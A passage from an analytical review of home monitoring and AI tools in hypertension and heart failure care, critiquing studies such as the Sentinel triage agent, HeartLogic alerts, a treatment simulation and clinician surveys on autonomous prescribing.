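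The reports of side effects are slightly inconsistent. The Hospitalist (2019) quotes Akshay Desai, who led the study, as saying that the programme had "a lower rate of adverse events", but also reports slightly more low blood pressure, high potassium and worsening kidney function than in usual care. None of these events was serious or led to a hospital stay. NEJM Journal Watch described the result as a trade-off between better treatment and an adverse effect. Faster titration would be expected to cause a small increase in side effects, and staff who test blood after every change will also find more abnormal results.

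Michael Rich, a cardiologist quoted by Reuters Health, noted that the participants were younger than the comparison group and had better kidney function, which both make it easier to raise doses. Clinicians also chose whether to take part, and most of the heart failure specialists declined. COPILOT-HF, a randomised trial of the same approach, should remove these differences. Its design paper, *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy in Heart Failure*, describes a plan to compare navigator-led titration with education for patients and clinicians, in patients with any ejection fraction.

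Data on how often the pharmacists rejected the software's proposals, and why, would be more useful for assessing automation. The application kept full audit logs, so the hospital should be able to count the rejections.

### An autonomous lifestyle coach

The autonomous system in *The Effect of an AI-Based, Autonomous, Digital Health Intervention Using Precise Lifestyle Guidance* (Leitner, 2024), a hypertension study with 141 participants, gave lifestyle advice but no drug advice. Each participant had a blood pressure cuff, an activity tracker and a daily questionnaire about food, stress and mood. The software used these data to train a separate model for each person and estimate which habit was most strongly linked to their blood pressure. It then sent them a weekly text message about that habit, drawn from a set of 37 recommendations written with physicians, such as walking more or eating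 less salt.

A person stepped in only after two critical readings in a row (above 180/110 or below 90/60). The system then emailed the care team, at most once a week for each patient. Among the 102 people who completed 24 weeks, this happened 11 times, in six patients. The low number is encouraging for workload, but it depends on the thresholds and excludes patients who dropped out. It also does not show whether the system missed anyone who needed help.

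Systolic pressure was 8.1 mm Hg lower after 24 weeks in participants who stayed. The study had no control group, and 84% of participants were already taking blood pressure drugs, which the study did not hold constant. Some of the fall could therefore have come from their own doctors' prescriptions.

These results are early evidence that software can coach patients and pass on extreme readings with little staff time. They don't show whether it can change drugs safely. Poor advice to walk more usually does little harm, but a wrong dose can injure the kidneys, and the coaching software never had to check a potassium result. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, discussed below with legal authority, does involve drugs, but it covers renewals rather than changes.

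### More recent programmes

van Steenkiste, Mbau and colleagues (2026), in *Home Blood Pressure Telemonitoring and Hypertension Management in Kenya*, give an unusually clear count of what happens to alerts. The 84 patients in their analysis generated 1,677 alerts, and the platform handled 35% of them by itself, using workflows that clinicians had written. A nurse handled the rest. Only 138 alerts, about one in 12, led to a clinical action such as a drug change. The nurse's work came to 52 minutes per patient over nine months, but the researchers calculated this from assumed times, such as five minutes for a call, and did not time the work.

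The share of patients below 140/90 rose from 0% to 72% in six months. It could only go up, because everyone had to be above 140/90 to enrol. But the typical patient went from two drugs to three, so some of the improvement is probably real.

Several of these studies have authors with ties to companies. The Kenyan paper lists Luscii, which makes the platform, among its authors' affiliations. The lifestyle coach study has four authors, three of whom founded the company that has licensed the coach. *Clinical and Engagement Results of a Nationwide Comprehensive Remote Patient Care Hypertension Program* (Feldman, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a US service and has authors from Cadence, a remote-care company. Such ties do not make the results wrong, but a company has more to gain from publishing a good result than a poor one, and almost any programme for high blood pressure will show a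 good result if there is no control group.

### Regression to the mean and drop-out

Blood pressure varies, so a group selected for a high reading will include many people whose reading was higher than usual for them. The group's next readings will be lower on average even if nobody is treated, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose that patients' true systolic pressures average 135 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 15, and that a single clinic reading varies around a patient's true pressure with a standard deviation of 10. The share of the variation between readings that reflects real differences between patients is 15² / (15² + 10²), or 0.69. For patients whose first reading is 155, the expected second reading is:

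135 + 0.69 × (155 − 135) ≈ 149

These patients' measured blood pressure would be expected to fall by 6 mm Hg even if a programme enrolled them and did nothing. The expected fall would be about 3 mm Hg if they were enrolled because their readings averaged 155 mm Hg over three separate visits. The Mass General Brigham programme accepted either a single recent high reading or an average of three.

The lifestyle study illustrates the problem. Every participant had a clinic reading of at least 140/90 before joining, but only 55 of the 141 were still that high in their first week at home. Regression to the mean, lower pressure at home and newly started drugs could all have contributed. Systolic pressure later fell by 14.2 mm Hg in participants who began in the highest category and by 3.9 mm Hg in those who began below 130/80. Regression to the mean would produce this gradient, but it would not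 normally produce a fall in people who started low, so something else must have lowered their readings, perhaps the coaching, a drug change or getting used to the cuff.

A comparison group helps because its members' readings also regress to the mean. In the Boston hypertension programme, the education-only group barely changed, which suggests that regression explains little of the 9.7 mm Hg fall. But people in that group had turned down home monitoring and drug changes, and they may have been less willing to take their existing tablets. The British randomised trials found differences of 3.4 to 8.8 mm Hg, so the programme's true effect is probably somewhat smaller than its results suggest.

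*Outcomes of Team-Based Digital Monitoring of Patients With Multiple Chronic Conditions*, a 2025 study of a nurse and pharmacist service in San Diego, instead compares patients' blood pressures before and after referral over 24 months. A series of earlier readings can show whether a doctor referred the patient at a temporary peak, but other changes that happened at the same time could also explain a difference in blood pressure.

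Drop-out can make results look even better. In the lifestyle study, a third of those who began in the highest category had dropped out by 24 weeks, compared with about a quarter of the others. If the 37% of Boston patients who became unreachable or dropped out had no lasting fall in pressure, and everyone else had the full 9.7 mm Hg, the average fall across all enrolled patients would be about 6 mm Hg. Drop-out can also hide side effects. Velasco, Baksh and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerability and Adverse Effects in a Specialized Heart Failure Guideline‐Directed Medical Therapy Optimization Program*, analysed 254 patients who had successfully completed the programme, so anyone who left because a drug made them ill would not be included.

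### Patients missing from the data

| Programme | Who could not join | Who was lost or sent little |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hypertension | People over 80; those whose pressure drops on standing; those with very weak kidneys; those too heavy for the cuff | 37% unreachable or dropped out |
| Boston heart failure | Frail people and those at risk of falls; those with a history of missed treatment; non-English speakers | 81% of eligible patients never joined |
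| Lifestyle coach | People who use a walking aid; those without a smartphone; non-English speakers | 28% gone by 24 weeks |
| Kenyan telemonitoring | People without access to a smartphone; those with severe kidney disease or a recent stroke or heart attack | 16% lost; 22% of scheduled readings sent |

The Boston hypertension programme did more than most to include a wide range of patients. It relied mainly on telephone calls, offered blood-pressure cuffs that connect over the mobile network, and set a looser target for frail patients. Enrolment and results were similar across racial, ethnic and language groups.

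Even with free equipment, many patients did not send enough readings. Mass General Brigham's *Patients Struggle to Measure Blood Pressure at Home* reports on 3,390 patients in the hypertension programme whom staff asked for 28 readings in a week. A third sent none and another 14% sent between one and 11, so nearly half sent fewer than the 12 that the algorithm requires before anyone changes a dose.

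Staff tried to contact 200 patients who had dropped out of the combined blood pressure and cholesterol programme or become unreachable, and about 30% responded. Many of those who responded felt that their condition was under control, preferred their own doctor or didn't want more drugs. The condition of the other 70% is unknown. Some may have been well and others in hospital. If a system alerts clinicians only to abnormal readings, patients who stop sending readings trigger no alert, even if they are ill.

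## Tests of AI systems on stored records and in simulation

Researchers can test software on readings that patients sent in the past, or have it treat simulated patients. Both methods are quick and cheap, and a wrong answer harms nobody. But stored records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, and simulated patients can respond only in ways the programmers thought of.

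### How Sentinel sorts readings

Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested Sentinel, an AI agent that sorts home readings by urgency but does not choose or change drugs. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, and belongs to AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors patients with chronic diseases at home.

When a reading arrives, the agent can use 21 software tools to look things up, most of them in the patient's record. In the test it always fetched the patient's basic details, diagnoses, drugs, past readings, and hospital and clinic visits. It then chose whether to look further, for example at doctors' notes or records of recent phone calls. It averaged about 14 lookups for readings it rated as emergencies and nine for those it dismissed. Each reading ended up at one of four levels:

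- **Emergency:** contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- **Urgent:** contact the patient within 24 hours.
- **Monitor:** review the reading within 14 days.
- **Not an issue:** do nothing.

One reading in the test was a weight of 72.05 kg, which cannot be interpreted without the patient's record. The patient was 87, took a diuretic and had left hospital the day before. Her weight had been about 67 to 69 kg until two days earlier, and her oxygen level was lower than usual. The agent rated the reading urgent, but most of the clinicians who saw it rated it "not an issue". Of two physicians who later reviewed the case, one called it urgent and the other an emergency.

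The test used 500 readings from 340 patients, all from one weekday in 2026: 228 blood pressures, 195 oxygen levels and 77 weights. The patients were 70 years old on average and had a median of 19 recorded conditions. About 45% had hypertension and 32% had heart failure. For each reading, the agent could see only data that existed when the patient took the reading.

Three clinicians from a panel of three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated each reading, and the majority rating became the reference. The researchers left 33 readings out of the accuracy figures because each of the three clinicians gave a different rating. Of the remaining 467, the majority rated 24 as emergencies and 80 as urgent, for a total of 104 "actionable" readings.

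### Comparison with fixed and adaptive thresholds

Kim and colleagues ran two simpler systems on the same readings. In this comparison, sensitivity is the share of actionable readings that a system flagged, specificity is the share of other readings that it did not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were actionable.

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive thresholds |
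|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.5% | 98.1% | 18.3% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 59.2% | 93.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Actionable readings missed, out of 104 | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| False alarms, out of 363 other readings | 52 | 148 | 22 |

The agent raised about a third as many false alarms as the fixed thresholds, but it missed ten more actionable readings. It recognised 23 of the 24 emergencies, so at least 11 of its 12 misses were urgent cases rather than emergencies. The study did not measure what happened to those patients, so it cannot show whether the reduction in false alarms justified the additional misses.

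The fixed thresholds were also a weak comparator for false alarms. They classed as urgent any single systolic reading above 140 and any weight gain of more than one kilogram in a day, even in a patient without heart failure. The HOME BP software reacted to a single high reading only if it was above 180/110. A harder test would tune the fixed rules to match the agent's sensitivity and then compare the number of false alarms.

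The adaptive system had the opposite fault. It compared each reading with the patient's own average over the past 30 days, and its main rule classed a reading as urgent only if it was more than three standard deviations from that average. A system like this detects change, so it misses patients whose readings are always dangerous. If a patient's systolic pressure averaged 185 with a standard deviation of 8, the rule would not flag a high reading until it passed 209. The system also could not issue alerts for patients with fewer than ten earlier readings.

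### Comparison with clinicians

The paper claims that the agent outperformed every individual clinician at detecting both emergencies and actionable readings. Its own results contradict the claim about actionable readings. One nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21, while the agent caught 19 of the same 21. The difference is only one reading, and she also rated a third of her readings higher than her colleagues did.

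The agent reportedly detected 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians only 60%. The researchers scored each clinician against the other two who had rated the same reading, provided those two agreed. If all three called a reading an emergency, each scored a hit. If two called it an emergency and the third called it urgent, the third scored a miss and the other two got no score. A clinician was therefore counted as missing an emergency only when the other two outvoted them.

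There were 24 emergencies and 40 scored ratings, which is possible only if the clinicians were unanimous on eight emergencies and split two to one on the other 16:

3 × 8 + 1 × 16 = 40

The eight unanimous cases gave 24 hits out of 40, or 60%. This figure therefore measures how often these clinicians agreed with each other, not how often they overlooked a patient in danger.

The researchers judged the agent against the same pairs, so the comparison is somewhat informative. But the agent called 56 of the 467 readings emergencies, more than twice as many as the majority did, and the majority gave 33 of those 56 a lower rating. Anyone who uses the top rating more often will match more of the emergencies that others see. There were also few emergencies, so recognising 23 out of 24 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 79%.

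The reviewers' ratings are a weak reference standard, because all three reviewers agreed on only 42.8% of the 500 readings. One physician was consistent on only 11 of 20 repeated readings. One reviewer called 0.8% of readings emergencies, while another called 16% emergencies. On average, two clinicians gave the same rating 59.7% of the time, and a clinician and the agent did so 62.1% of the time. The study's most convincing result is that the agent disagreed with the clinicians about as much as they disagreed with each other. Without data on patient outcomes, nobody can tell who was right when they differed.

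The clinicians had unlimited time, but their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, which is too short to read much of a record with 19 conditions in it. They saw a prepared summary, while the agent gathered its own information and took a median of 94.5 seconds. In practice, a nurse who was unsure might ring the patient to ask about chest pain or breathlessness, but neither the reviewers nor the agent could do this.

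All six reviewers are co-authors of the paper. Every author lists AnsibleHealth as an affiliation, and the company paid for the study. The reviewers did not see the agent's ratings, which limited their ability to favour the agent, but the next step had no such blinding.

The agent rated 105 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. Two physicians re-graded the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they rated all 17 higher than the original majority had, and the paper concludes that none was a genuine error. But the physicians could see the earlier ratings and the agent's full reasoning for a higher rating before giving their own, so automation bias could easily have influenced them. In six of the 17 cases they settled on a lower level than the agent had, but the paper still counts these in the agent's favour.

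Nobody re-graded the 38 readings that the agent rated lower than the majority did, although rating a reading too low is more likely to harm a patient. The re-grading could therefore show whether the agent's apparent false alarms were justified, but not whether its apparent misses were real. A fairer test would mix both kinds of disagreement and hide which rating came from the agent.

Kim and colleagues also ran 100 readings through the agent five times each. It gave the same rating all five times for 83 of them, though consistent ratings can still be wrong. It was least consistent about urgent readings, so the same reading might be rated as needing a call within a day on one run and a review within two weeks on another.

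The paper is more cautious in its limitations section than in its abstract. It acknowledges that the data come from one organisation, that the results apply only to the model tested, that nobody has checked accuracy by age, sex or race, and that any effect on hospital admissions or deaths remains unproven. The company's clinical team followed up every reading that a reviewer rated urgent or higher, so the team may know what happened to some of these patients, but the paper does not report this. Models released since the study may be more accurate but may also make different mistakes, so AnsibleHealth would have to repeat the test before switching.

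An outside team would be better placed to do that. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people how urgently to seek care. The researchers found that the tool may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. ChatGPT Health does a different job from Sentinel, so this finding does not transfer directly, but it does show what independent testers can find in a product already in wide use.

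Kim and colleagues present Sentinel as an affordable way to provide the kind of care that reduced deaths in TIM-HF2, at $0.34 per reading. The agent only sorts readings, which is closer to what the Fontane software did in TIM-HF2 than to what the physicians did. The $0.34 covers running the language model but not the staff who would answer its alerts.

### How many alerts are worth answering

The share of alerts worth answering depends heavily on the share of readings that need action, which was 22% in the Sentinel study. For every 1,000 readings at the study's rates, the agent would catch 197 that need action, miss 26 and raise 111 false alarms, so about two in three alerts would be worth a clinician's time.

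Most home readings come from patients who are stable. If *p* is the share of readings that need action, the positive predictive value is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose that only 2% of readings need action, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

PPV = (0.885 × 0.02) / (0.885 × 0.02 + 0.143 × 0.98) ≈ 0.11

| Per 1,000 readings | Sentinel, 22% need action | Sentinel, 2% need action | Fixed thresholds, 2% need action | Adaptive thresholds, 2% need action |
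|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 197 | 18 | 20 | 4 |
| Missed | 26 | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 16 |
| False alarms | 111 | 140 | 400 | 59 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

The agent is as accurate in the second column as in the first, but eight in nine of its alerts are now false. A clinic with 1,000 patients who each send one reading a day would get about 158 alerts daily. Answering them would take 13 hours at five minutes each, the time the Kenyan researchers assumed for a call. Staff are likely to develop alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when too many are unimportant, and may then also ignore the 18 that matter. For half the alerts to be real without the agent missing more cases, specificity would have to rise from 85.7% to about 98.2%.

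The assumed 2% may be too high. The TIM-HF2 staff started one medication change for every 289 readings (0.35%), although they also took other kinds of action. In the Kenyan programme, about one alert in 12 (8%) led to a clinical action, close to the 11% calculated here.

The calculation may be too pessimistic about the agent's specificity, which could well be higher in a healthier group. A reading of 124/76 is easier to dismiss in an otherwise healthy person than in someone with 19 conditions and a recent hospital stay. Measuring the difference would require a test in a healthier group.

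The readings the agent misses may matter less than the table suggests, because most patients send another reading the next day. If the agent's errors on different days were unrelated, it would miss a lasting problem two days in a row only about 1.3% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher, because the agent usually repeats its answers and would see almost the same record on the second day.

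### Alerts from implanted devices

Some implanted defibrillators contain software that warns of decompensation. HeartLogic, made by Boston Scientific, combines heart sounds, breathing, electrical resistance across the chest, heart rate and physical activity into a single index. It raises an alert when the index reaches 16.

*A Multisensor Algorithm Predicts Heart Failure Events in Patients With Implanted Devices*, by Boehmer, Hariharan and colleagues, reports on an algorithm developed on data from 500 patients and tested on held-out data from another 400. The test group had 50 heart failure events, meaning admissions or unscheduled visits with intravenous treatment. The algorithm detected 70% of them, with a median warning of 34 days. It also raised 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient-year, or about 470 over the 320 patient-years of the test. That is about 13 unexplained alerts for every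 event it detected.

*Results of the Precision Event Monitoring for Patients With Heart Failure* (Sauer, Stolen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, PREEMPT-HF, which followed 2,155 patients at 103 sites for a year and found similar accuracy. Sensitivity was 78.3%, with 1.18 false alarms per patient-year. Boston Scientific reports 1.25 alerts per patient-year in total, so about 94% of alerts were false.

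That is a worse positive predictive value than Sentinel would have if 2% of readings needed action, but the workload would be far lighter. A clinic with 1,000 such patients would get between three and four alerts a day, compared with 158, and staff could check each one by telephone. The number of alerts per day matters as much as the share that are real, and a system with a high share of false alarms can still be usable if it raises few alerts.

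Neither patients nor clinicians saw the alerts in PREEMPT-HF, which makes its false-alarm rate easier to interpret. If a clinician sees an alert and raises the diuretic dose, the patient may stay out of hospital, and a correct alert then looks false. Studies in which clinicians did see the alerts usually avoid this problem by having them judge whether each alert was justified, but the result then depends on their judgement.

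In *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring*, 104 patients had 100 alerts, and clinicians judged 60 of them meaningful. In 48 of those cases they had not known about the problem, and 43 led to some clinical action. By this standard there were only 0.37 unneeded alerts per patient-year, but about a third of the heart failure admissions came without an alert. *Performance of a HeartLogicTM Based Care Path* counted an alert as correct if it preceded fluid retention, whether or not the patient went to hospital, and reported 0.23 unexplained alerts per patient-year.

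| Study of HeartLogic | What the alert had to predict | Sensitivity | False or unexplained alerts per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehmer and colleagues | Heart failure admission, or unscheduled visit with intravenous treatment | 70% | 1.47 |
| Sauer and colleagues | Heart failure admission or outpatient visit | 78.3% | 1.18 |
| *Performance of a HeartLogicTM Based Care Path* | Fluid retention | 79% | 0.23 |

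The sixfold range in the last column probably has more to do with the definitions than with the device.

The alerts are related to heart failure admissions. In *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*, all 15 heart failure admissions happened while the patient's alert was active. Patients spent 9% of the year in that state, so only one or two of the admissions would have occurred during an alert by chance. But the average alert lasted 36 days, and the clinician still has to decide when in that period to act, and how.

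Comparisons between algorithms are harder to trust. *Comparative Diagnostic Efficacy of HeartLogic and TriageHF Algorithms in Remote Monitoring* (Ledesma Oloriz, García Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) compared HeartLogic with Medtronic's TriageHF at one Spanish hospital. TriageHF had a sensitivity of 97% and HeartLogic 67%. But the 27 patients with HeartLogic had only about three episodes of heart failure in total, so the 67% seems to mean that HeartLogic detected two of three episodes.

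In the same study, positive predictive value depended heavily on how often events occurred. TriageHF had lower specificity (76% against 94%) but three times the positive predictive value (18% against 6%). Its patients had far more episodes, about 0.84 each compared with 0.12, so a larger share of its alerts preceded one.

Patients without an implant could use a wearable sensor. *Non-Invasive Wearable Technology to Predict Heart Failure Decompensation*, a 2025 review, reports that a wearable in the LINK-HF study detected 76% to 87.5% of decompensations with a specificity of 85%. The median warning came 6.5 to 8.5 days before the decompensation, much later than with HeartLogic but early enough to change a diuretic. The review found that many other wearables missed too many episodes or raised too many false alarms.

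None of these accuracy figures shows that patients benefit, and the fluid alerts in OptiLink HF did not improve outcomes.

### A simulation of drug treatment

Routine care involves choosing treatment as well as sorting readings. Singh and colleagues used simulated patients with hypertension or type 2 diabetes to test software that makes this choice. Every week, the software chose one of three levels of medication and decided whether to contact the patient. It learned from the records of simulated clinicians. Half of these clinicians were slow to raise doses, 30% were quicker, and 20% were quick and also contacted patients often.

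The best version of the software brought 18% of simulated hypertension patients under control, compared with 14% for the simulated clinicians. In diabetes, the figures were 42% and 27%. This version gave more weight to the clinicians whose patients had done best. Without that weighting, the software did no better than the clinicians in hypertension (14%) and worse in diabetes (16%).

These figures depend on how the simulated patients work. In each week, a hypertension patient's systolic pressure is:

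*P* − *R* × (1 − e^(−*w*/4)) × *T* + random error

*P* is the pressure without treatment, *R* is the most that the current dose level can lower it, and *w* is the number of weeks at that level. *T* is 1 in a week when the patient takes her tablets and 0 in a week when she does not. The average patient starts at 160, and the highest dose level can lower her pressure by at most 20. After eight weeks at that level, her pressure would be about 143, but it would return to 160 in any week without tablets.

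Control means staying below 130 mm Hg for four weeks in a row, which the average simulated patient cannot do on any dose. Only about a fifth of the patients could average below 130 even if they took every tablet, so the software's 18% is close to the highest rate possible in this simulation. The software and the clinicians differed much less in average pressure than in control rate, with a fall of 14.6 mm Hg under the software and 13.8 under the clinicians.

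Much of the gain may also have come from contacting patients rather than from better dosing. Contact raises the chance that a patient takes her tablets that week by 30 percentage points. The average patient takes them in 70% of weeks, so the chance of four good weeks in a row is 0.7⁴, or 24%. With contact every week, it rises to 92%. The scoring also barely penalizes contact. The software gains 2.5 points for each patient who ends the simulation under control and loses 0.005 for each contact, so it would take 500 contacts to cancel out one success. A real service would have to pay someone to make those calls, or find out whether patients respond to automated ones. The published results do not separate the effects of contact and dosing.

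The scoring method also affected the results. Singh and colleagues argue for rewarding partial progress, such as a 15 mm Hg fall in blood pressure, as well as full control, but in their own simulation this did worse than rewarding only the final result. With the clinician weighting, it produced control in 12% of hypertension patients and 17% of diabetes patients, both below the rates for the simulated clinicians. The researchers suggest that the reward for partial success was too large, which left little incentive for further improvement.

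A second experiment examined recommendations that are not carried out, a problem that may also affect optima4BP. One version of the software was trained only in settings where half of its recommendations took effect. Another was trained in a range of settings and was also given the rate in each. When half of the recommendations took effect, the second version lowered systolic pressure by 13.9 mm Hg and the first by 11.3. When 90% took effect, the first version's results hardly improved, because its training had produced a plan suited to the lower rate. A system trained on one hospital's records could have the same problem at another.

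### What simulated patients leave out

The drugs in this simulation have no side effects. The simulation does not model potassium levels or kidney failure, and the software is not penalized for a systolic pressure of 95. It loses only 0.01 points for each change of medication, so it could put every patient on the highest dose in the first week with almost no effect on its score. The frail 84-year-old who had fallen twice would then get the same treatment as a healthy 50-year-old.

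The simulated patients are also too predictable. Their weekly readings vary with a standard deviation of only 4 mm Hg, whereas Rose and colleagues estimated 5.1 mm Hg for a whole month's result in real patients. Nobody in the simulation starts taking ibuprofen, uses a badly fitting cuff or stops sending readings. The simulation uses three levels of medication instead of separate drugs, so the software never has to choose between amlodipine, which can cause swollen legs, and lisinopril, which can require a blood test.

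Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is "quantitatively stylized" and say it tests the structure of their approach, not how well it would work in a clinic. The simulation did not include their proposed scheme for passing risky decisions to clinicians, which is discussed below with oversight designs.

A better simulator could correct some of these faults, though even the one the FDA accepted for insulin had gaps at first. A heart failure simulator would need to model at least potassium, kidney function, fluid and the effects of several drugs at once. Researchers would also have to check its predictions against real patients, including the rare ones who react badly, for whom they have the least data.

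### Why agreement with clinicians does not establish benefit

Language models might also choose the drugs. Skalidis and colleagues found that evaluations of these models specifically for hypertension were still lacking, but their literature search ended in December 2024 and does not cover any later tests. The closest evidence they cite is from emergency medicine, where the models' pooled accuracy at sorting patients by urgency was about 86% (uncertainty range 64% to 98%).

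A simple way to test such a model is to give it stored cases and count how often it chooses the same drug and dose as the clinician did. This can expose a dangerous model. For example, one that raises the lisinopril dose in patients with a potassium of 5.7 mmol/L can be rejected without a trial. A high rate of agreement with clinicians is much harder to interpret.

One reason is that clinicians often leave doses too low, which is why people want software to adjust them. A model that matched their past decisions perfectly would leave the same patients undertreated, and one that raised doses sooner would score lower. Researchers can instead use a guideline or a panel of experts as the reference. This partly solves the problem, but a panel still judges only the record. If the record of the 58-year-old on lisinopril does not mention her ibuprofen, the model and the experts may all wrongly agree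 on 20 mg.

Researchers could instead look at what happened to patients whose treatment matched the model's choice. The difficulty here is that clinicians treat sicker patients more intensively. Take a hypothetical group of 200 patients with heart failure, half of them stable and half getting worse. Suppose that a higher diuretic dose cuts everyone's risk of admission by a quarter, and that clinicians give it mostly to those who are getting worse:

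| | Higher dose | Same dose |
|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 24 of 80 admitted (30%) | 8 of 20 admitted (40%) |
| Stable | 1.5 of 20 admitted (7.5%) | 8 of 80 admitted (10%) |
| Everyone | 25.5 of 100 admitted (25.5%) | 16 of 100 admitted (16%) |

The higher dose helps both kinds of patient, but in the combined figures in the bottom row it seems to raise admissions from 16% to 25.5%. Software trained on that row would withhold a useful treatment. Researchers can adjust for how sick each patient was, but only if the record contains the signs that worried the clinician. A nurse who hears a patient stop for breath in the middle of a sentence may arrange a higher dose without recording the breathlessness.

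The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records, and it had related problems. It was trained on data from intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and aimed to reduce deaths within 90 days. Its choices looked better than the doctors' on stored data. Singh and colleagues describe a later analysis, which found that the software's recommendations depended on how the researchers had divided patients into categories, and that part of its advantage over the doctors came from the scoring method.

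## Surveys and experiments on clinicians as overseers

Prior approval and alert-only oversight both rely on clinicians to correct the software's mistakes. Prior approval requires them to spot a bad order among many good ones, while alert-only oversight requires them to take over a case when the software stops.

### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. About a quarter worked in internal medicine and a tenth in family medicine, and 86% already used AI at work. Most respondents came from one university-linked hospital system, although the researchers recruited through email lists at several institutions. They expect the results to lean somewhat negative because the topic is polarising.

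The survey covered whether AI agents should be able to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For renewals of low-risk drugs, 23.5% of respondents supported this for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or lower for high-risk renewals and for all new prescriptions, and more than 83% opposed these uses.

The questions covered renewals and new drugs but not dose changes to an existing drug, the decision that best suits automation. It is therefore unclear how respondents would have judged an increase in amlodipine from 5 to 10 mg. The survey also did not define "low-risk" or provide evidence about the software's performance. Clinicians might answer differently about a system that has narrow operating limits and has succeeded in a trial.

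LaRocco and colleagues then described to respondents a mechanism that stops the agent and escalates the case when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Most respondents (67.4%) chose the strongest answer available, that they would not permit AI prescribing without this mechanism. That answer does not establish that they would support AI prescribing with it, because someone who opposes AI prescribing altogether could truthfully answer the same way. The figures imply that at least about half the sample both gave this answer and opposed unsupervised new prescriptions. The researchers did not ask whether respondents would support AI prescribing once the mechanism was in place. Respondents also disagreed about who should set the threshold, though only 5.3% chose the AI company.

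Respondents read four cases in which an AI agent's new prescription led to a serious reaction, and rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. Organisations scored higher on average than individuals in all four cases. But the individual score combines the clinician with the patient, who received the lowest rating every time, so this comparison does not show that respondents blamed clinicians less than organisations.

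The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and a clinician had agreed with its prescription. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know how uncertain the software is. But in both cases with escalation, the clinician had also approved the prescription, which could explain much of the added responsibility. The clinician's rating was only 0.16 points higher when the agent had reported low rather than high confidence.

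In written comments, respondents worried most about being blamed for the software's mistakes, regardless of who might be legally liable. One noted that renewal requests also remind clinicians when a patient is due for follow-up. Automating renewals would remove that reminder unless the software replaced it.

### How much autonomy the three requirements leave

LaRocco and colleagues set three minimum requirements for autonomous prescribing: the model must have calibrated confidence, distinguish gaps in its knowledge from real clinical ambiguity, and give a traceable reason for each decision.

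A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If the system makes 100 dose changes with 95% confidence in each, about 95 should be right. The survey supports escalation more clearly than calibration, because the definition given to respondents did not explain what "calibrated" means. Respondents rated an "uncalibrated" agent as less safe than one with no escalation, perhaps because of the label.

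Software should respond differently to ambiguity, when the evidence does not favour one drug, and ignorance, when the patient is unlike those in the training data. A patient whose blood pressure is still high on lisinopril might do equally well with amlodipine or chlorthalidone, so the software can show the clinician both options. If the patient has a kidney transplant and the model was trained on very few such people, LaRocco and colleagues want the software to show only the clinical data, because any recommendation would be poorly founded. Respondents partly agreed. In cases of ambiguity, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options, but in cases of ignorance, 46.9% wanted the data alone and 36.9% still wanted the options.

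The software has to record a traceable reason for each decision at the time it makes the decision, so that someone can examine the reason later. The model's average accuracy cannot show why a particular patient received 20 mg.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that a system meeting these requirements would resemble "a heavily supervised decision-support tool more than an autonomous agent". That depends on how many decisions fall below the confidence threshold. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 dose changes and is at least 99% confident in 800 of them. It would make those 800 by itself, with about eight errors at most if its confidence is well calibrated, and clinicians would review the other 200. The software would still have a great deal of autonomy. If only 100 changes reached the threshold, clinicians would review the other 900 and the claim would be true. The survey measured opinions and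 did not test software, so it cannot show whether the claim is true. The requirement for a traceable reason does not reduce autonomy, since software can record its reasons without waiting for anyone to read them.

The claim seems more plausible for a language model treating complex patients than for a rules engine with narrow operating limits. A rules engine can record which rule it applied and exclude any patient outside its limits without estimating its confidence. LaRocco and colleagues consider the objection that a narrow scope and cautious design could make a system safe enough, but reply that each decision still needs an auditable signal of uncertainty. A missing or outdated potassium result could be that signal for a lisinopril increase.

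Calibration is also limited because it describes an average. A system that is right 99% of the time overall could be wrong much more often in the few patients with weak kidneys. A confidence threshold would also miss the 58-year-old's unrecorded ibuprofen.

### What interviews add

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the US who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI. Judging by their job titles, most were researchers, students or executives rather than practising clinicians. They disagreed about what "agentic" means, but nearly all said current systems need human oversight. One called the systems "0% autonomous". That description is too strong for medical software in general, since some systems dose insulin automatically, but the interviews were mainly about newer AI agents.

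Participants blamed this on unclear liability and weak evaluation as well as the software's errors. One said that an error rate unacceptable in an emergency room might be tolerable in primary care, where mistakes can be corrected at follow-up. That reasoning applies better to hypertension than to decompensated heart failure. Another described an assistant for programming brain implants that cut the clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five, even though the clinician still reviewed the result. Software that needs a clinician's prior approval can therefore still save time, although this example doesn't show how many mistakes the review catches.

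Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also write that systems are operating with less autonomy as marketing promises more. A single round of interviews can show a gap between actual and promised autonomy, but not a trend.

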